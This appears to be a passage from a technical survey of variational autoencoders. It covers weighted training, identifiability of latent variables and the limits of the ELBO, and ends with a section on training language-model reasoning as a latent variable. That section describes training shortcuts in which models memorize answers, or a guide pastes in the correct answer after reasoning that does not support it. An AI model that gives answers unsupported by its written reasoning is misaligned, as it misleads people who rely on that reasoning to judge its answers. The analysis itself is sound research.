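The methods in the first two columns of scores train both the encoder and the decoder differently. In a related model with the weighted decoder update, however, adding the weighted encoder update to sleep-phase training improved the score only from −93.4 to −91.9. This gain of 1.5 nats is small compared with the differences of 11 to 13 nats in the table, so most of the improvement probably comes from the weighted decoder update. The last column shows that a richer family still helps after reweighting, especially with a single layer.

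Unlike the importance-weighted autoencoder, reweighted wake-sleep gives the encoder a better gradient as the number of samples K grows. Le and colleagues found that, for models that branch on discrete choices, such as grammars, both the generative network and the encoder improved with more samples. They also cite a result that the number of samples needed is related to exp(KL(p ‖ q)). A divergence of 10 nats would mean about 22,000 samples, so weighting cannot make up for a very poor encoder.

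*Learning to learn generative programs with Memoised Wake-Sleep* (2020) presents a method for models whose latent variables are short programs. The method stores the best programs found so far for each observation and trains both the generative model and the encoder on them, so a good program is not lost when the encoder fails to propose it again. The memory required grows with the size of the data set.

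### Fitting the decoder first

Yacoby and colleagues, whose linear example lost most of its correlation under the ELBO, propose separating the two tasks completely. Their method, Likelihood Before Inference (LiBI), has three steps:

1. Fit the decoder by approximate maximum likelihood, without a variational family.
2. Hold the decoder constant and train the encoder on the ELBO.
3. Use the encoder's means as a new starting point and repeat.

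In the second step, only the inference gap can change, so the encoder cannot affect the model's fit. The third step should be unnecessary in theory, but it helps the first step escape poor local optima.

The first step is difficult because the likelihood is still intractable. Yacoby and colleagues use an additional network to assign each observation a single value z_n, and maximize the average of log p(x_n|z_n). A penalty keeps the distribution of the assigned values close to a standard Gaussian. Without it, the values could all shrink toward zero while the decoder scaled them back up. The reconstructions would stay the same, but samples from the prior would no longer resemble the data.

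They compared LiBI with a VAE on four synthetic problems. The mismatch statistic compares generated samples with real ones, and lower is better.

| Data | VAE log-likelihood | LiBI log-likelihood | VAE mismatch | LiBI mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two measurements | −3.15 ± 0.04 | −2.99 ± 0.03 | 1.62 ± 0.12 | 0.06 ± 0.05 |
| The same, with outputs cubed | −5.85 ± 0.63 | −8.90 ± 3.98 | 4.86 ± 1.82 | 1.75 ± 2.75 |
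| Linear, four measurements | 6.73 ± 0.23 | 7.85 ± 0.05 | 15.28 ± 7.98 | 0.10 ± 0.08 |
| Möbius transformation | 1.88 ± 0.05 | 1.91 ± 0.05 | 0.38 ± 0.20 | 0.17 ± 0.06 |

On the first problem, LiBI nearly reaches the true distribution's log-likelihood of −2.97. On the cubed data, its log-likelihood is lower than the VAE's. Yacoby and colleagues call log-likelihood unreliable for these data because they had difficulty estimating it even with 5,000 importance samples per observation. LiBI does better on the mismatch statistic, but the statistic's spread is larger than its value, so the cubed data provide little evidence about which method is better.

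All four problems are made easier by giving the decoder the same architecture as the true one and fixing its noise variance at the true value. If training also learned the noise variance, using a single z per observation could repeat the failure of zero-temperature EM, where the noise estimate went to zero. Checking that the assigned values look Gaussian is also much harder with 50 latent variables than with two.

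### Sampling from the posterior

The gradient of log p(x) is an average over the true posterior, so a method that could sample from the posterior would need no correction. Markov chain Monte Carlo does this approximately. One version starts from the encoder's z and repeats the step

z ← z + (s/2)∇_z log p(x, z) + √s ε,

where s is a small step size and ε is fresh Gaussian noise. The step uses only the joint distribution, because p(x) does not depend on z. After enough steps, z is close to a posterior sample, whatever the posterior's shape, and the decoder can train on it directly.

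The main weakness is that the chain can need many steps, each requiring a pass through the decoder and back for every observation and every update. If the chain is too short, z stays near its starting point, and the decoder again trains largely on the encoder's distribution. Posteriors with separate peaks are the hardest. In the noise-free XOR model, a chain that changes one bit at a time can never get from (0, 1) to (1, 0), because both intermediate pairs have probability zero, so it stays at whichever pair the encoder proposed. Bornschein and Bengio cite this difficulty in moving between peaks as a reason to prefer independent weighted samples.

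Rohleff and Schropp's 2026 algorithm uses the weighted approach for drug models. Its heavy-tailed sampling distribution also guards against the problem in the coughing patient example, where q gives no probability to part of the posterior.

### The limit of better training

With enough computation, several of these methods can bring the decoder's gradient arbitrarily close to that of maximum likelihood. For the two hidden bits, this removes the penalty on the XOR decoder but does not favor it over the decoder that copies z₁, since both have the same likelihood. Which one training reaches would then depend on the starting point. Yacoby and colleagues therefore allow extra constraints in the first step of LiBI, such as a minimum amount of information between x and z, though this one would not separate the two decoders, because both give log 2 nats. Correcting the gradient also removes the pull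 toward orthogonal columns, which had helped to recover the true factors in some image data. Maximum likelihood may leave the latent variables undetermined, in which case even an exact posterior is exact only for the model that training happened to reach.

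## What a tight bound and a high likelihood certify

Since very different models can share the highest possible likelihood, a successful training run establishes less about the latent variables than about the data. Someone who reports such a run could be making any of three claims:

- Accurate inference: the encoder's q(z|x) matches the posterior of the trained model.
- Good fit: the model's p(x) matches the distribution of the observations.
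- Correct latents: the model's latent variables match the hidden factors that produced the observations, apart from harmless changes such as a swap of names.

In the clinic example, inference is accurate if q gives flu the same probability as the model's posterior. The fit is good if the model predicts the right share of coughing patients. The latents are correct if the variable named "flu" tracks influenza infections. Checking that would require evidence beyond a count of coughs, such as laboratory tests.

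| Evidence | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of new observations, or a comparison of generated and real samples | Good fit |
| Difference between the ELBO and a reliable estimate of log p(x) | Accurate inference |
| ELBO alone | Good fit and accurate inference combined |
| Recovery of latent values that the model itself generated | Accurate inference, on the model's own data |
| Measurements of the hidden factors, or the effects of changing them | Correct latents |

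The average ELBO reaches its maximum, −H(p_data), only if the model fits the data distribution perfectly and inference is exact. That maximum is unknown for photographs or text, so in practice a higher ELBO is evidence for some combination of better fit and more accurate inference. Even a model that reaches the maximum can have the wrong latents.

### A family of models with the same score

Yacoby and colleagues give an example with one parameter, θ. It uses the earlier model with one latent variable and one measurement, x = θz + noise, but sets the noise variance to 1 − θ². Every θ between −1 and 1 then gives the same p(x), a standard Gaussian. The posterior is also Gaussian, with mean θx and variance 1 − θ², so a Gaussian encoder can make the bound tight for every θ. The table compares two values of θ on data drawn from a standard Gaussian.

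| | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean of z for x = 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Posterior variance of z | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Probability that z exceeds 0.5, for x = 1 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Information z carries about x (nats) | 0.005 | 0.83 |
| Average log p(x) | −1.419 | −1.419 |
| Average ELBO | −1.419 | −1.419 |

Suppose z is the severity of an illness, and a doctor treats patients whose severity probably exceeds 0.5. The doctor would treat a patient with x = 1 under the second model but not under the first.

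No score computed from the observations alone can distinguish these models, because any such score has the same distribution under each. This includes the ELBO, the likelihood of new patients and the realism of generated samples. More data would not help, since a statistician's posterior over θ would still equal their prior after a million patients. The encoder's outputs, pooled over all patients, follow a standard Gaussian for every θ, so comparing them with the latent prior cannot distinguish the models either.

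The usual remedies for uninformative latents don't apply here, since inference is already exact and the decoder is only linear. In a version with two measurements, Yacoby and colleagues moved variance between the decoder and the noise, again without changing p(x). But this changed how correlated the posterior was, so the ELBO with a mean-field encoder differed between models. It was highest for the model with the least correlated posterior, but that model's latents carried neither the most nor the least information about x.

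### Repeated measurements of one factor

Extra measurements can determine θ. Suppose three instruments measure the same z, each with its own θ_j and independent noise. The covariance between instruments i and j is c_ij = θ_iθ_j, so θ₁² = c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃, and similarly for θ₂² and θ₃². If none of the covariances is zero, the data determine every θ_j, except that all the signs can flip together.

This assumes that only z links the instruments. Three instruments barely test that assumption, because three parameters can usually reproduce three covariances. Four instruments give six covariances but only four parameters, so the model can fail to fit. A good fit would show that one shared factor is enough to explain the covariances, though that factor need not be the illness the doctor has in mind.

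Knowing every parameter still does not reveal each patient's z. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, revisits a dispute about this that began when Edwin Wilson reviewed Charles Spearman's 1927 book on general intelligence. Let ẑ be the best linear prediction of z from the measurements, and let ρ² be its squared correlation with z. Take a standard Gaussian s that is independent of the measurements, and define

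z′ = ẑ + √(1 − ρ²) s and z″ = ẑ − √(1 − ρ²) s.

Both variables satisfy all the model's assumptions about z, but their correlation is 2ρ² − 1. At ρ² = 0.5 the correlation is zero, so two researchers could agree on every parameter and still use "the factor" to mean uncorrelated quantities.

More instruments reduce the ambiguity. If each has θ² = 0.5, then ρ² = n/(n + 1) for n instruments. The lowest possible correlation between two admissible factors is then 0 for one instrument, 0.82 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. Peeters proves that the ambiguity disappears only as the number of measurements grows without limit. The theorem assumes that the number of factors stays finite and that each factor influences a fixed share of the measurements, with no influence fading to zero.

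In the 1980s, David Bartholomew argued that all this is ordinary posterior uncertainty, which a statistician can report. Peeters agrees that reporting this uncertainty is important but argues that doing so does not settle which factor the model describes. For a VAE, an exact posterior already includes the uncertainty about each patient, but the two uncorrelated constructions are a reason not to name a latent variable from the decoder's weights alone.

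Peeters also treats posterior collapse as the extreme case, with ρ² near zero, and attributes it to deep generative models rather than to how they are trained. The mathematical connection is sound, but the attribution is too broad, because He et al. prevented collapse in their text models by changing only the training schedule.

### Nonlinear decoders

With several Gaussian latent variables, a linear model also leaves the axes undetermined, as the rotation in the factor analysis example showed. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that non-Gaussian latents remove this ambiguity, because rotating independent non-Gaussian variables generally makes them dependent, and this dependence is detectable in the data. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact to separate mixed signals.

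The method loses its guarantee when the mixing can be nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are then always infinitely many solutions. For example, if the measurements are a person's height and weight, one solution is height and the percentile of weight among people of the same height. The percentile is uniform at every height, so the two quantities are independent, and together they determine height and weight exactly. Another solution is weight and the percentile of height among people of the same weight. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence absurd, since any observed variable could then count as an independent component.

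*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that if a model's fixed prior has two or more coordinates, all independent, then infinitely many invertible functions leave the prior unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. One such function converts each coordinate to a standard Gaussian through its percentiles, rotates the Gaussians so that all of them mix, and converts the results back. A decoder that reverses these steps and then applies the original decoder has exactly the same p(x) as the original.

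The ELBO can still differ between the two decoders, which is how a mean-field encoder can favor orthogonal columns. But applying an invertible change of z to both q and the posterior leaves the KL divergence between them unchanged, so both decoders have the same ELBO if the variational family is rich enough to include the transformed q. The theorem therefore does not rule out success in practice, but any success has to come from built-in assumptions that happen to suit the data.

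Locatello and colleagues tested whether common methods have such assumptions. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images with known factors, using six variants of the VAE objective, six strengths of regularization and 50 random seeds. They scored how well individual latent variables matched individual factors. The objective explained 37% of the variance in these scores on average. The objective and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the seed explained the rest.

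Someone without labels would have to pick a good model by its reconstruction error, its divergence from the prior or its ELBO, and none of these had a consistent relationship with the scores. Settings chosen with labels on one data set did not transfer well to another. They did at least as well as randomly chosen settings in 59.3% of trials when the same score was used on both data sets, and in 54.9% when the score changed too. Guessing would give about 50%.

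All the models shared one architecture and had ten latent variables, and the images were far simpler than photographs. But simple images with independent factors should have been a favorable test, so the ELBO's failure to identify the good runs is strong evidence against relying on it to find them.

### What the value of the ELBO hides

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, treat the two terms of the reconstruction form as separate costs: the distortion D, which is the average of −log p(x|z), and the rate R, which is the average divergence from q to the prior. The ELBO contains only their sum, but separately they bracket the information I that z carries about x under the encoder:

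H(p_data) − D ≤ I ≤ R.

In the one-parameter family, both inequalities hold with equality. Raising θ from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the rate by 0.825 nats and lowers the distortion by the same amount, so the ELBO does not change.

Alemi and colleagues found that trained networks can also fit the data while barely using the latent variable. They generated data from a binary latent variable that carried 0.5 nats about x and used networks flexible enough to fit the data with or without it. Training on the ELBO fitted the data but gave a rate of only 0.0002 nats. Training the same model with a target rate of 0.5 nats fitted the data equally well and recovered the two original groups almost perfectly. Dozens of random starts gave essentially the same results.

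Runs of one architecture on MNIST differed only in the weight on the rate. With a weight of 1, the ELBO was −80.3 nats and the rate was 6.2 nats, and reconstructions kept the digit's identity and stroke width. With a weight of 1.1, the ELBO was −80.6 nats and the rate was 0.0004 nats, and the model reconstructed an 8 as a 3. The 0.3-nat difference in ELBO would be easy to overlook in a table of results. On OMNIGLOT, 14 models had ELBOs within about 0.8 nats of the best, but their rates ranged from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats.

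Reporting the rate and distortion separately, as Alemi and colleagues recommend, would reveal a collapsed model, but it would not show whether the information in z is about the right factor. If we knew from an outside source that z carries 0.5 nats in the one-parameter family, θ would have to be 0.795 or −0.795, but we cannot learn that amount of information from the observations. In the binary experiment, the target rate came from the known data-generating process.

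A high ELBO does not guarantee accurate inference either. In an example from *InfoVAE* (Zhao, Song and Ermon, 2017), the data are the numbers −1 and 1, and the decoder can choose any mean and variance for each z. If it outputs a mean of 1 for positive z and −1 for negative z, with standard deviation s, the density at both data points grows without limit as s shrinks. The exact posterior for x = 1 is the positive half of the prior. If the encoder instead outputs a Gaussian q with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.1, then at s = 10⁻¹⁰ the ELBO is 7.8 nats, even though q is 13.6 nats from the posterior. Zhao and colleagues prove that the ELBO and this gap can both go to infinity if the encoder's means move outward and s shrinks fast enough.

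The ELBO can be high despite this error, but the error does not raise it. With the same decoder, moving the encoder's mean from 5 to 1 would raise the ELBO by 12 nats. Setting a minimum for s would prevent the infinite score.

Zhao and colleagues expect a milder version of the problem to occur with images, because an image has many more coordinates than z. For a Gaussian with variance 1, an error of 0.1 in every coordinate of the mean lowers the bound by 61 nats across 12,288 color values but only 0.5 nats across 100 latent variables. A network that cannot get both right may therefore sacrifice accurate inference to improve the fit, whereas the adapted decoders described earlier sacrificed fit to improve inference.

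At the end of training, the value of the ELBO depends on surprisingly little. Lücke, Forster and Dai (2020), in *The ELBO of Variational Autoencoders Converges to a Sum of Three Entropies*, proved that whenever the gradient of a standard Gaussian VAE is zero,

average ELBO = ½ E_data[Σ_h log τ_h²] − (n/2) log(2πe v),

where τ_h is the encoder's standard deviation for latent coordinate h, n is the number of observed coordinates and v is the learned noise variance. This is the average entropy of q minus the entropies of the prior and the decoder.

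The proof uses two conditions that hold at such a point. The best v equals the average squared reconstruction error per coordinate, so the error cancels out of the reconstruction term. The decoder can also rescale each latent coordinate, so the average of z_h² under the encoder must equal 1, its value under the prior. The formula then no longer contains the means that the two networks output.

In the one-parameter family, τ² and v both equal 1 − θ². Their logarithms cancel, leaving −½ log(2πe) = −1.419 for every θ. The formula holds only when the noise variance is learned. With v fixed at 1.2, as in the earlier collapse example, it gives −1.510 instead of the correct −1.427.

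In *The ELBO of Variational Autoencoders Converges to a Sum of Entropies*, Damm, Forster and colleagues (2023) found the formula accurate enough at the points training reaches in practice. *Learning Sparse Codes with Entropy-Based ELBOs* (2023) extends the result to sparse coding. Agreement with the formula is a useful sign that training has settled, but it doesn't show that the solution is good, because the formula also holds at poor local maxima and at saddle points, where some change to the parameters would still raise the ELBO.

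### Small divergences with large errors

Even for a fixed model, a nearly tight bound does not guarantee accurate posterior means and variances. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, constructed pairs of one-dimensional distributions, each with a single peak, in which the divergence from q to the posterior is small but the error is as large as one likes:

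| Divergence from q to the posterior | Error that can be arbitrarily large |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 nats | Error in the mean, in units of the posterior's standard deviation |
| Below 0.3 nats | Error in the mean, in units of q's standard deviation |
| Below 0.12 nats | Ratio of the posterior's variance to q's variance |

In the last row, q is a standard Gaussian and the posterior is a t-distribution, which looks similar to q near the center but has much heavier tails. With 2.02 degrees of freedom, the posterior's variance is 101, while q's is 1. The divergence averages over samples from q, which almost never reach the tails, but the posterior's variance depends heavily on the tails. A doctor who relied on q would greatly underestimate the chance of an extreme value.

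These examples depend on distributions with unusual shapes. If q and the posterior are both Gaussian with the same variance, a divergence of 0.12 nats means that the mean is off by about half a standard deviation, and smaller divergences mean smaller errors. But we can't tell the posterior's shape from the ELBO. Huggins and colleagues also note that the divergence in applications can easily range from 1 to nearly 500 nats, well above the values in the table.

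The Wasserstein distance does limit these errors. It is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the version based on squared distances is at most ε, the mean and each standard deviation are off by at most ε. The KL divergence alone cannot give such a guarantee because it has no units and stays the same if z changes from meters to millimeters. Huggins and colleagues therefore bound the Wasserstein distance by combining the ELBO with an upper bound on log p(x) and information about the tails of q.

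A popular diagnostic, k̂, estimates how heavy the tail of the importance weights is. Its proponents regard values up to 0.5 as good, but Huggins and colleagues found poor approximations with small k̂.

Simulation-based calibration checks q without requiring the exact posterior. It draws z from the prior, generates x with the decoder, draws 99 samples from q(z|x), and records the original z's rank among them. If q equals the posterior, the original z has the same distribution as the samples, so all 100 ranks are equally likely. If q is too narrow, the original z gets the lowest and highest ranks too often.

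Uniform ranks do not prove that q is accurate. An encoder that ignores x and always outputs the prior also passes, because the original z and the samples then all come from the same distribution. Ranking by log p(x|z) instead of z would expose this encoder, since the z that generated x usually gives x a higher likelihood than a random draw from the prior does.

The test also uses only data that the model generated, so a model that fits real patients badly can pass, and q may still fail on real patients who differ from the simulated ones. In the one-parameter family, every θ passes with its own exact encoder, so calibration cannot identify the correct latents.

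### Assumptions that identify the latents

The impossibility results apply to models with few restrictions. Additional information or a narrower model can make the latents identifiable, but identifiability then depends on an assumption that may not be testable from the observations.

**Auxiliary variables.** *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem et al., 2019) introduced the identifiable VAE, in which the prior over z depends on a second observed variable u, such as a class label or the time of a measurement. In the one-parameter family, suppose that severity averages 0 at one clinic and 1 at another, with the same spread at both. The average of x then differs between the clinics by exactly θ.

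This calculation assumes that the clinic affects x only through z. If the second clinic's instrument also reads c too high, the difference is θ + c, and researchers cannot separate θ from c using only records of x and the clinic. With several latents, the method also assumes that they are independent given u. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) calls this assumption restrictive because the prior cannot represent dependence between the latents. Researchers can check whether the learned latents are independent within each clinic, and dependence would count against the model. Even if the latents are independent, the clinic may still affect x directly.

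The proof is about the generative model, regardless of the method used to estimate it, so training on the ELBO with a restricted encoder could still miss the correct latents.

A 2022 theorem by Kivva and colleagues requires no auxiliary variable. It assumes that the prior is a mixture of Gaussians and restricts the decoder to piecewise linear functions, which many neural networks compute. Under some further conditions, the data determine z up to a linear transformation and a shift. That is enough to recover clusters, but a linear transformation can still mix the factors, as the rotation did in the sheared example.

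The conclusion here depends on the clusters in the latent space being Gaussian. A bad fit to the data can rule out a particular combination of prior and decoder, but this test is weak because a large enough network of this type can fit almost anything. Stronger restrictions leave fewer possible solutions. For example, Hyvärinen and Pajunen obtained a solution that is unique up to rotation by assuming two latents and a decoder that preserves angles.

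In the sheared mechanism, a drug that raises z₁ by one unit changes only the first measurement. In the rotated model, which had the higher ELBO, the same change requires raising y₁ by 0.85 and y₂ by 0.53. Someone who knows that the drug acts on a single factor can therefore reject the rotated model. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) applies this idea to cells. It treats the intervention as the auxiliary variable and assumes that each intervention changes only a few latent mechanisms.

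The important assumption is that each intervention moves only one latent. If the latents may be correlated, two drugs cannot test this assumption for two latents, because one can always choose axes so that each drug acts along only one. A third drug can test it, because its effect must line up with one of the existing axes if the assumption holds.

The simplest solution is to measure z directly for some patients. In the one-parameter family, θ is the slope of x on z. With z measured for 100 patients, the standard error of the estimated slope would be about 0.04 if θ = 0.9 and 0.10 if θ = 0.1, which is easily small enough to tell the two models apart.

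This approach assumes that the labels measure the intended factor and that the labeled patients resemble the others. Researchers can check the model's predictions of z against labels kept out of training, and a second laboratory can check the labels. Whether the predictions hold for unlabeled patients remains a matter of judgment unless the clinic chose at random whom to label. A few labels may also not overcome the ELBO's bias toward simple posteriors, as the semicircle data showed.

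*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to records of disaster losses, where some counties may systematically report too much or too little. It uses sensor measurements as proxies for the true damage. One VAE learns the damage from the proxies, and a second attributes the remaining error in the reports to a yes-or-no reporting bias. The method assumes that the reporting process does not affect the proxies. This is plausible for sensors, but the reports cannot establish it.

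Vishnubhatla and colleagues list which assumptions hold in each experiment. In the synthetic data, the bias is constant and never negative, and the true latents are available for checking. None of these three conditions holds in the real disaster records. Their identification proof also assumes that the latents are already known up to trivial changes. It therefore supports the calculation of the bias, but not the VAEs' recovery of the latents on which that calculation depends.

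### When prediction is enough

Many uses of a latent variable model do not require correct latents. Data compression, filling in missing pixels and detecting unusual observations depend on p(x), so every member of the one-parameter family works equally well for them. A classifier that takes z as input does not need the true factors, as long as z contains the relevant information and the classifier is trained on labeled data. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable evidence that better-separated factors let such classifiers learn from fewer examples, although few of their models separated the factors well.

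Peeters argues on pragmatic grounds that we are justified in treating a factor as real, even if nobody can name it, when the model describes the process adequately and recovers a stable factor from many measurements. This argument is more convincing for data such as satellite images, where thousands of measurements may share a few sources, than for a ten-item questionnaire. To check quickly whether data suit the factor model, Peeters proposes testing whether the inverse of their covariance matrix is nearly diagonal, but acknowledges that data can pass this test without following the model.

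Predicting x accurately is no longer enough when someone acts on z or when the distribution of z changes. If a treatment raises severity by one unit, the model with θ = 0.1 predicts that x will rise by 0.1, and the model with θ = 0.9 predicts 0.9. The models disagree in the same way if the clinic starts receiving patients who are one unit sicker on average. They made the same predictions for all the earlier patients, so their accuracy on those patients is no reason to prefer either forecast.

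## Written reasoning and explanations as latent variables in language models

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers use that text to decide whether to trust the answer. Several training methods treat the text as a latent variable. Their training data contain questions and correct answers but no reasoning, so the model has to infer the reasoning, as the clinic's model had to infer the illnesses.

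In this setting x is the question, z is the reasoning text and y is the answer. The observation is now y, and every distribution depends on x. One problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, gives Binkie a bowling score of 90 and Frankie 15 more than twice that. A model might write "2 × 90 = 180, and 180 + 15 = 195" as z and then answer 195. The probability of an answer averages over everything the model might have written first:

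p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z).

Here p(z|x) is the reasoning prior and p(y|x,z) is the answer model. The same language model usually supplies both. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so the methods use a sampler q(z|x,y), which may see the correct answer, and the bound

log p(y|x) ≥ E_q[log p(y|x,z)] − KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z|x)).

The posterior p(z|x,y) favors reasoning texts that the model is likely to write and that lead to the answer. The prior over these texts is usually trained too, unlike the fixed prior of a standard VAE, so training can shrink the divergence in the bound by moving either q or the prior toward the other.

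### Raising the bound without better reasoning

Suppose a model answering a question writes a sound argument half the time and a flawed one the other half. The probability of the correct answer is 0.9 after a sound argument and 0.1 after a flawed one, so p(y|x) = 0.5 and log p(y|x) = −0.693. The simplest q is the reasoning prior, which needs no extra network. The divergence term is then zero, and the bound is the average of log 0.9 and log 0.1, or −1.204. An answer model that gives the correct answer probability 0.5 regardless of the reasoning has the same likelihood, but its bound is −0.693. The bound is therefore 0.511 nats higher when the answer model ignores the reasoning, much as it was higher for the copying decoder than for XOR.

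Training can also raise the bound by making the model write sound arguments more often, which is the intended result and moves the bound toward log 0.9 = −0.105. Alternatively, the model can memorize the answer and give it probability 1 after any text, which raises the bound to zero on the training question but doesn't help with new questions. This memorization resembles posterior collapse under a strong decoder.

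The reasoning prior can adapt as well. If q stays fixed, the prior appears in the bound only through E_q[log p(z|x)], so training teaches it to imitate whatever q writes. The best prior is

p(z|x) = Σ_y p_data(y|x) q(z|x,y).

If every question has one correct answer, a flexible prior can match q exactly on the training set, and the divergence falls to zero whatever text q generates. Suppose q is given the answer to the bowling problem and generates "90 + 15 = 105, so the answer is 195". The prior learns to produce the same kind of text, the answer model copies 195 from the end, and the bound reaches its maximum even though the arithmetic is wrong. A test on new questions may reveal the problem, because the model then has no answer to copy.

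### A guide that pasted in the answer

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, ran into failures of this kind while developing their method, TRICE. They first tried reweighted wake-sleep, with a language model as q, which they call the guide. In their setup the answer is whatever comes at the end of the text, so p(y|x,z) is either 1 or 0 and the answer model cannot ignore z, but failures still appeared within z.

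Weighting had improved the fit of image models, but in some runs with written reasoning it shrank the reasoning to nothing. The weight of a correct text is a product of ratios p/q, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). When the model and the guide disagree, most of these ratios are slightly below one, and a few are large. At a typical ratio of 0.98, a text of 300 tokens has a weight of 0.002, while an empty text has a weight of 1. Small samples seldom include the large ratios, so the weighted updates favored short texts, and the model and guide both learned to write less.

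Careful tuning sometimes prevented this. The guide then followed the model's usual reasoning almost to the end and pasted in the correct answer, whether or not the reasoning supported it. In one run, the average divergence from the guide to the reasoning prior was about 0.61 nats for all the text before the final answer and 42.5 nats for the final answer. A typical pasted ending was about 3 × 10¹⁸ times as probable under the guide as under the prior. Phan and colleagues conclude that the guide was copying the answer, not reasoning backward from it. These figures describe the guide but do not show how far the model had moved toward it. The empty texts are better evidence that the guide and the model adapted to each other.

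TRICE uses the guide only to generate starting texts. It stores one text per question, draws a new attempt from the current model at each step, and replaces the stored text if the new attempt reaches the correct answer. The model then trains on the stored texts. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that targets the true posterior, so it is not limited to a variational family. The stored texts can still become outdated. At a success rate of 5%, the method replaces a text about once in 20 attempts, and the model may change considerably between replacements.

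On GSM8K, TRICE reached 74.7% accuracy. Tuning the same model on human-written reasoning gave 58.6%, and tuning it to answer without written reasoning gave 19.4%. A simpler method that draws several attempts and trains on the correct ones reached 77.9%, but on 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard it scored 64.6% to TRICE's 72.8%. The low GSM8K score without written reasoning suggests that the text helps the model reach its answers there. However, Phan and colleagues did not formally evaluate the reasoning itself, and they acknowledge that their procedure sometimes produces correct answers for the wrong reasons. They report that TRICE found "valid" reasoning for 98.8% of the GSM8K training questions, but they count any reasoning that ends in the correct answer as valid.

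### Reinforcement learning without a separate sampler

A common way to train reasoning is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, work out how this relates to the bound. The expected reward is p(y|x), and its gradient is p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x). Attempts that earn the reward are exact samples from the posterior, so there is no separate q for the model to adapt to. The extra factor p(y|x) only changes how much each question counts. A question the model solves 90% of the time gets 90 times the weight of one it solves 1% of the time. GRPO, a widely used variant that rescales the rewards, also favors easier questions, with a weight of √(p/(1 − p)), which is 3 at 90% and about 0.1 at 1%.

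Exact posterior samples can still contain bad reasoning. In the example with sound and flawed arguments, one correct answer in ten follows a flawed argument, and each of these answers receives the full reward.

This kind of training also needs answers that a program can check, which rules out most written proofs. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the check with the log-probability of a reference answer. Its method, JEPO, samples reasoning from the model, so its objective is the bound from the example. Tang, Wang and colleagues point out that this bound is tight if the reference answer has the same probability given every reasoning text. An answer model that ignores the reasoning meets this condition.

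JEPO can also average the answer's probability over several texts before taking the logarithm, as the importance-weighted autoencoder does. In the example, using four texts reduces the gap from 0.511 to 0.107 nats, which removes most of the advantage of ignoring the reasoning. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the four-text version did better than the single-text version and about as well on test questions as reinforcement learning with an answer checker.

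One part of JEPO's gradient makes helpful texts more probable, and another trains the model to give the reference answer after whatever text it has sampled. Tang and colleagues suspect that the second part encourages memorization even when the reasoning is poor. On MATH, they got the best results by multiplying it by 0.01 or less. On proofs, they needed a weight of around 1, and removing it lowered the test likelihood. Their explanation is that the reasoning for a proof is only an outline, so the model still has to learn to write the proof itself. That is plausible, but they measured only likelihood for proofs, and an answer model can improve likelihood without better outlines. JEPO did achieve a higher test likelihood than ordinary fine-tuning on the same proofs. Neither experiment tested whether the reasoning was correct.

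*Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents LaTRO, which also samples reasoning from the model being trained but keeps the original model as a fixed prior, so the prior cannot drift toward the sampler. The protection is weak, because on GSM8K the divergence is weighted by only 0.05. A divergence of 20 nats from the original model lowers the objective by 1 nat.

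Average accuracy on GSM8K rose by 12.5 percentage points across three models, and Mistral-7B gained the most, rising from 47.8% to 67.3%. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark, the average gain was about 1 point. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the version of each model with the best test accuracy. They also give sample responses to illustrate the reasoning, but too few to estimate how often the steps are correct. On the bowling problem, Mistral-7B answered 45 before training and 165 after ordinary fine-tuning, while the LaTRO version reached 195 by correct steps.

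### Samplers that see the answer

Sampling reasoning without the answer wastes effort on hard questions, where few attempts succeed. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) notes that correct reasoning can also score badly because the model words its answer differently from the reference. A sampler that is given the answer can avoid both problems, but it can also produce reasoning that relies on the answer instead of deriving it.

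Zhou and colleagues give their sampler the answer as a hint, but warn that training it on the ordinary bound can make it leak the answer into the reasoning. They therefore train it on reasoning texts that the model generated without the hint, weighting each text by how often it leads to a correct answer. The sampler learns to imitate the model's own successful reasoning, which should make it less likely to produce shortcuts.

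The trained sampler then writes eight texts per question, and a final model learns from them. The correct weight for each text includes the ratio p(z|x)/q(z|x,y), a product over thousands of tokens that is too noisy to use. Zhou and colleagues replace it with its geometric mean per token. For a text of 1,000 tokens whose true ratio is e^−50, the replacement is e^−0.05, or about 0.95. So a text the model would almost never have written keeps nearly its full weight, and the reasoning prior can move a long way toward the sampler. Zhou and colleagues ran only one round of training, so the sampler and the model could not repeatedly adapt to each other.

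The choice of sampler, q, affected the trained model's accuracy. Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, averaged 55.7% on five math benchmarks after training with the hinted sampler, and 48.2% when the reasoning came from a model without the hint. Fine-tuning on the original data set, which already included reasoning by stronger models, gave 51.4%. All the reported results are benchmark scores, so they don't show whether the reasoning became sounder.

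### Thoughts behind ordinary text

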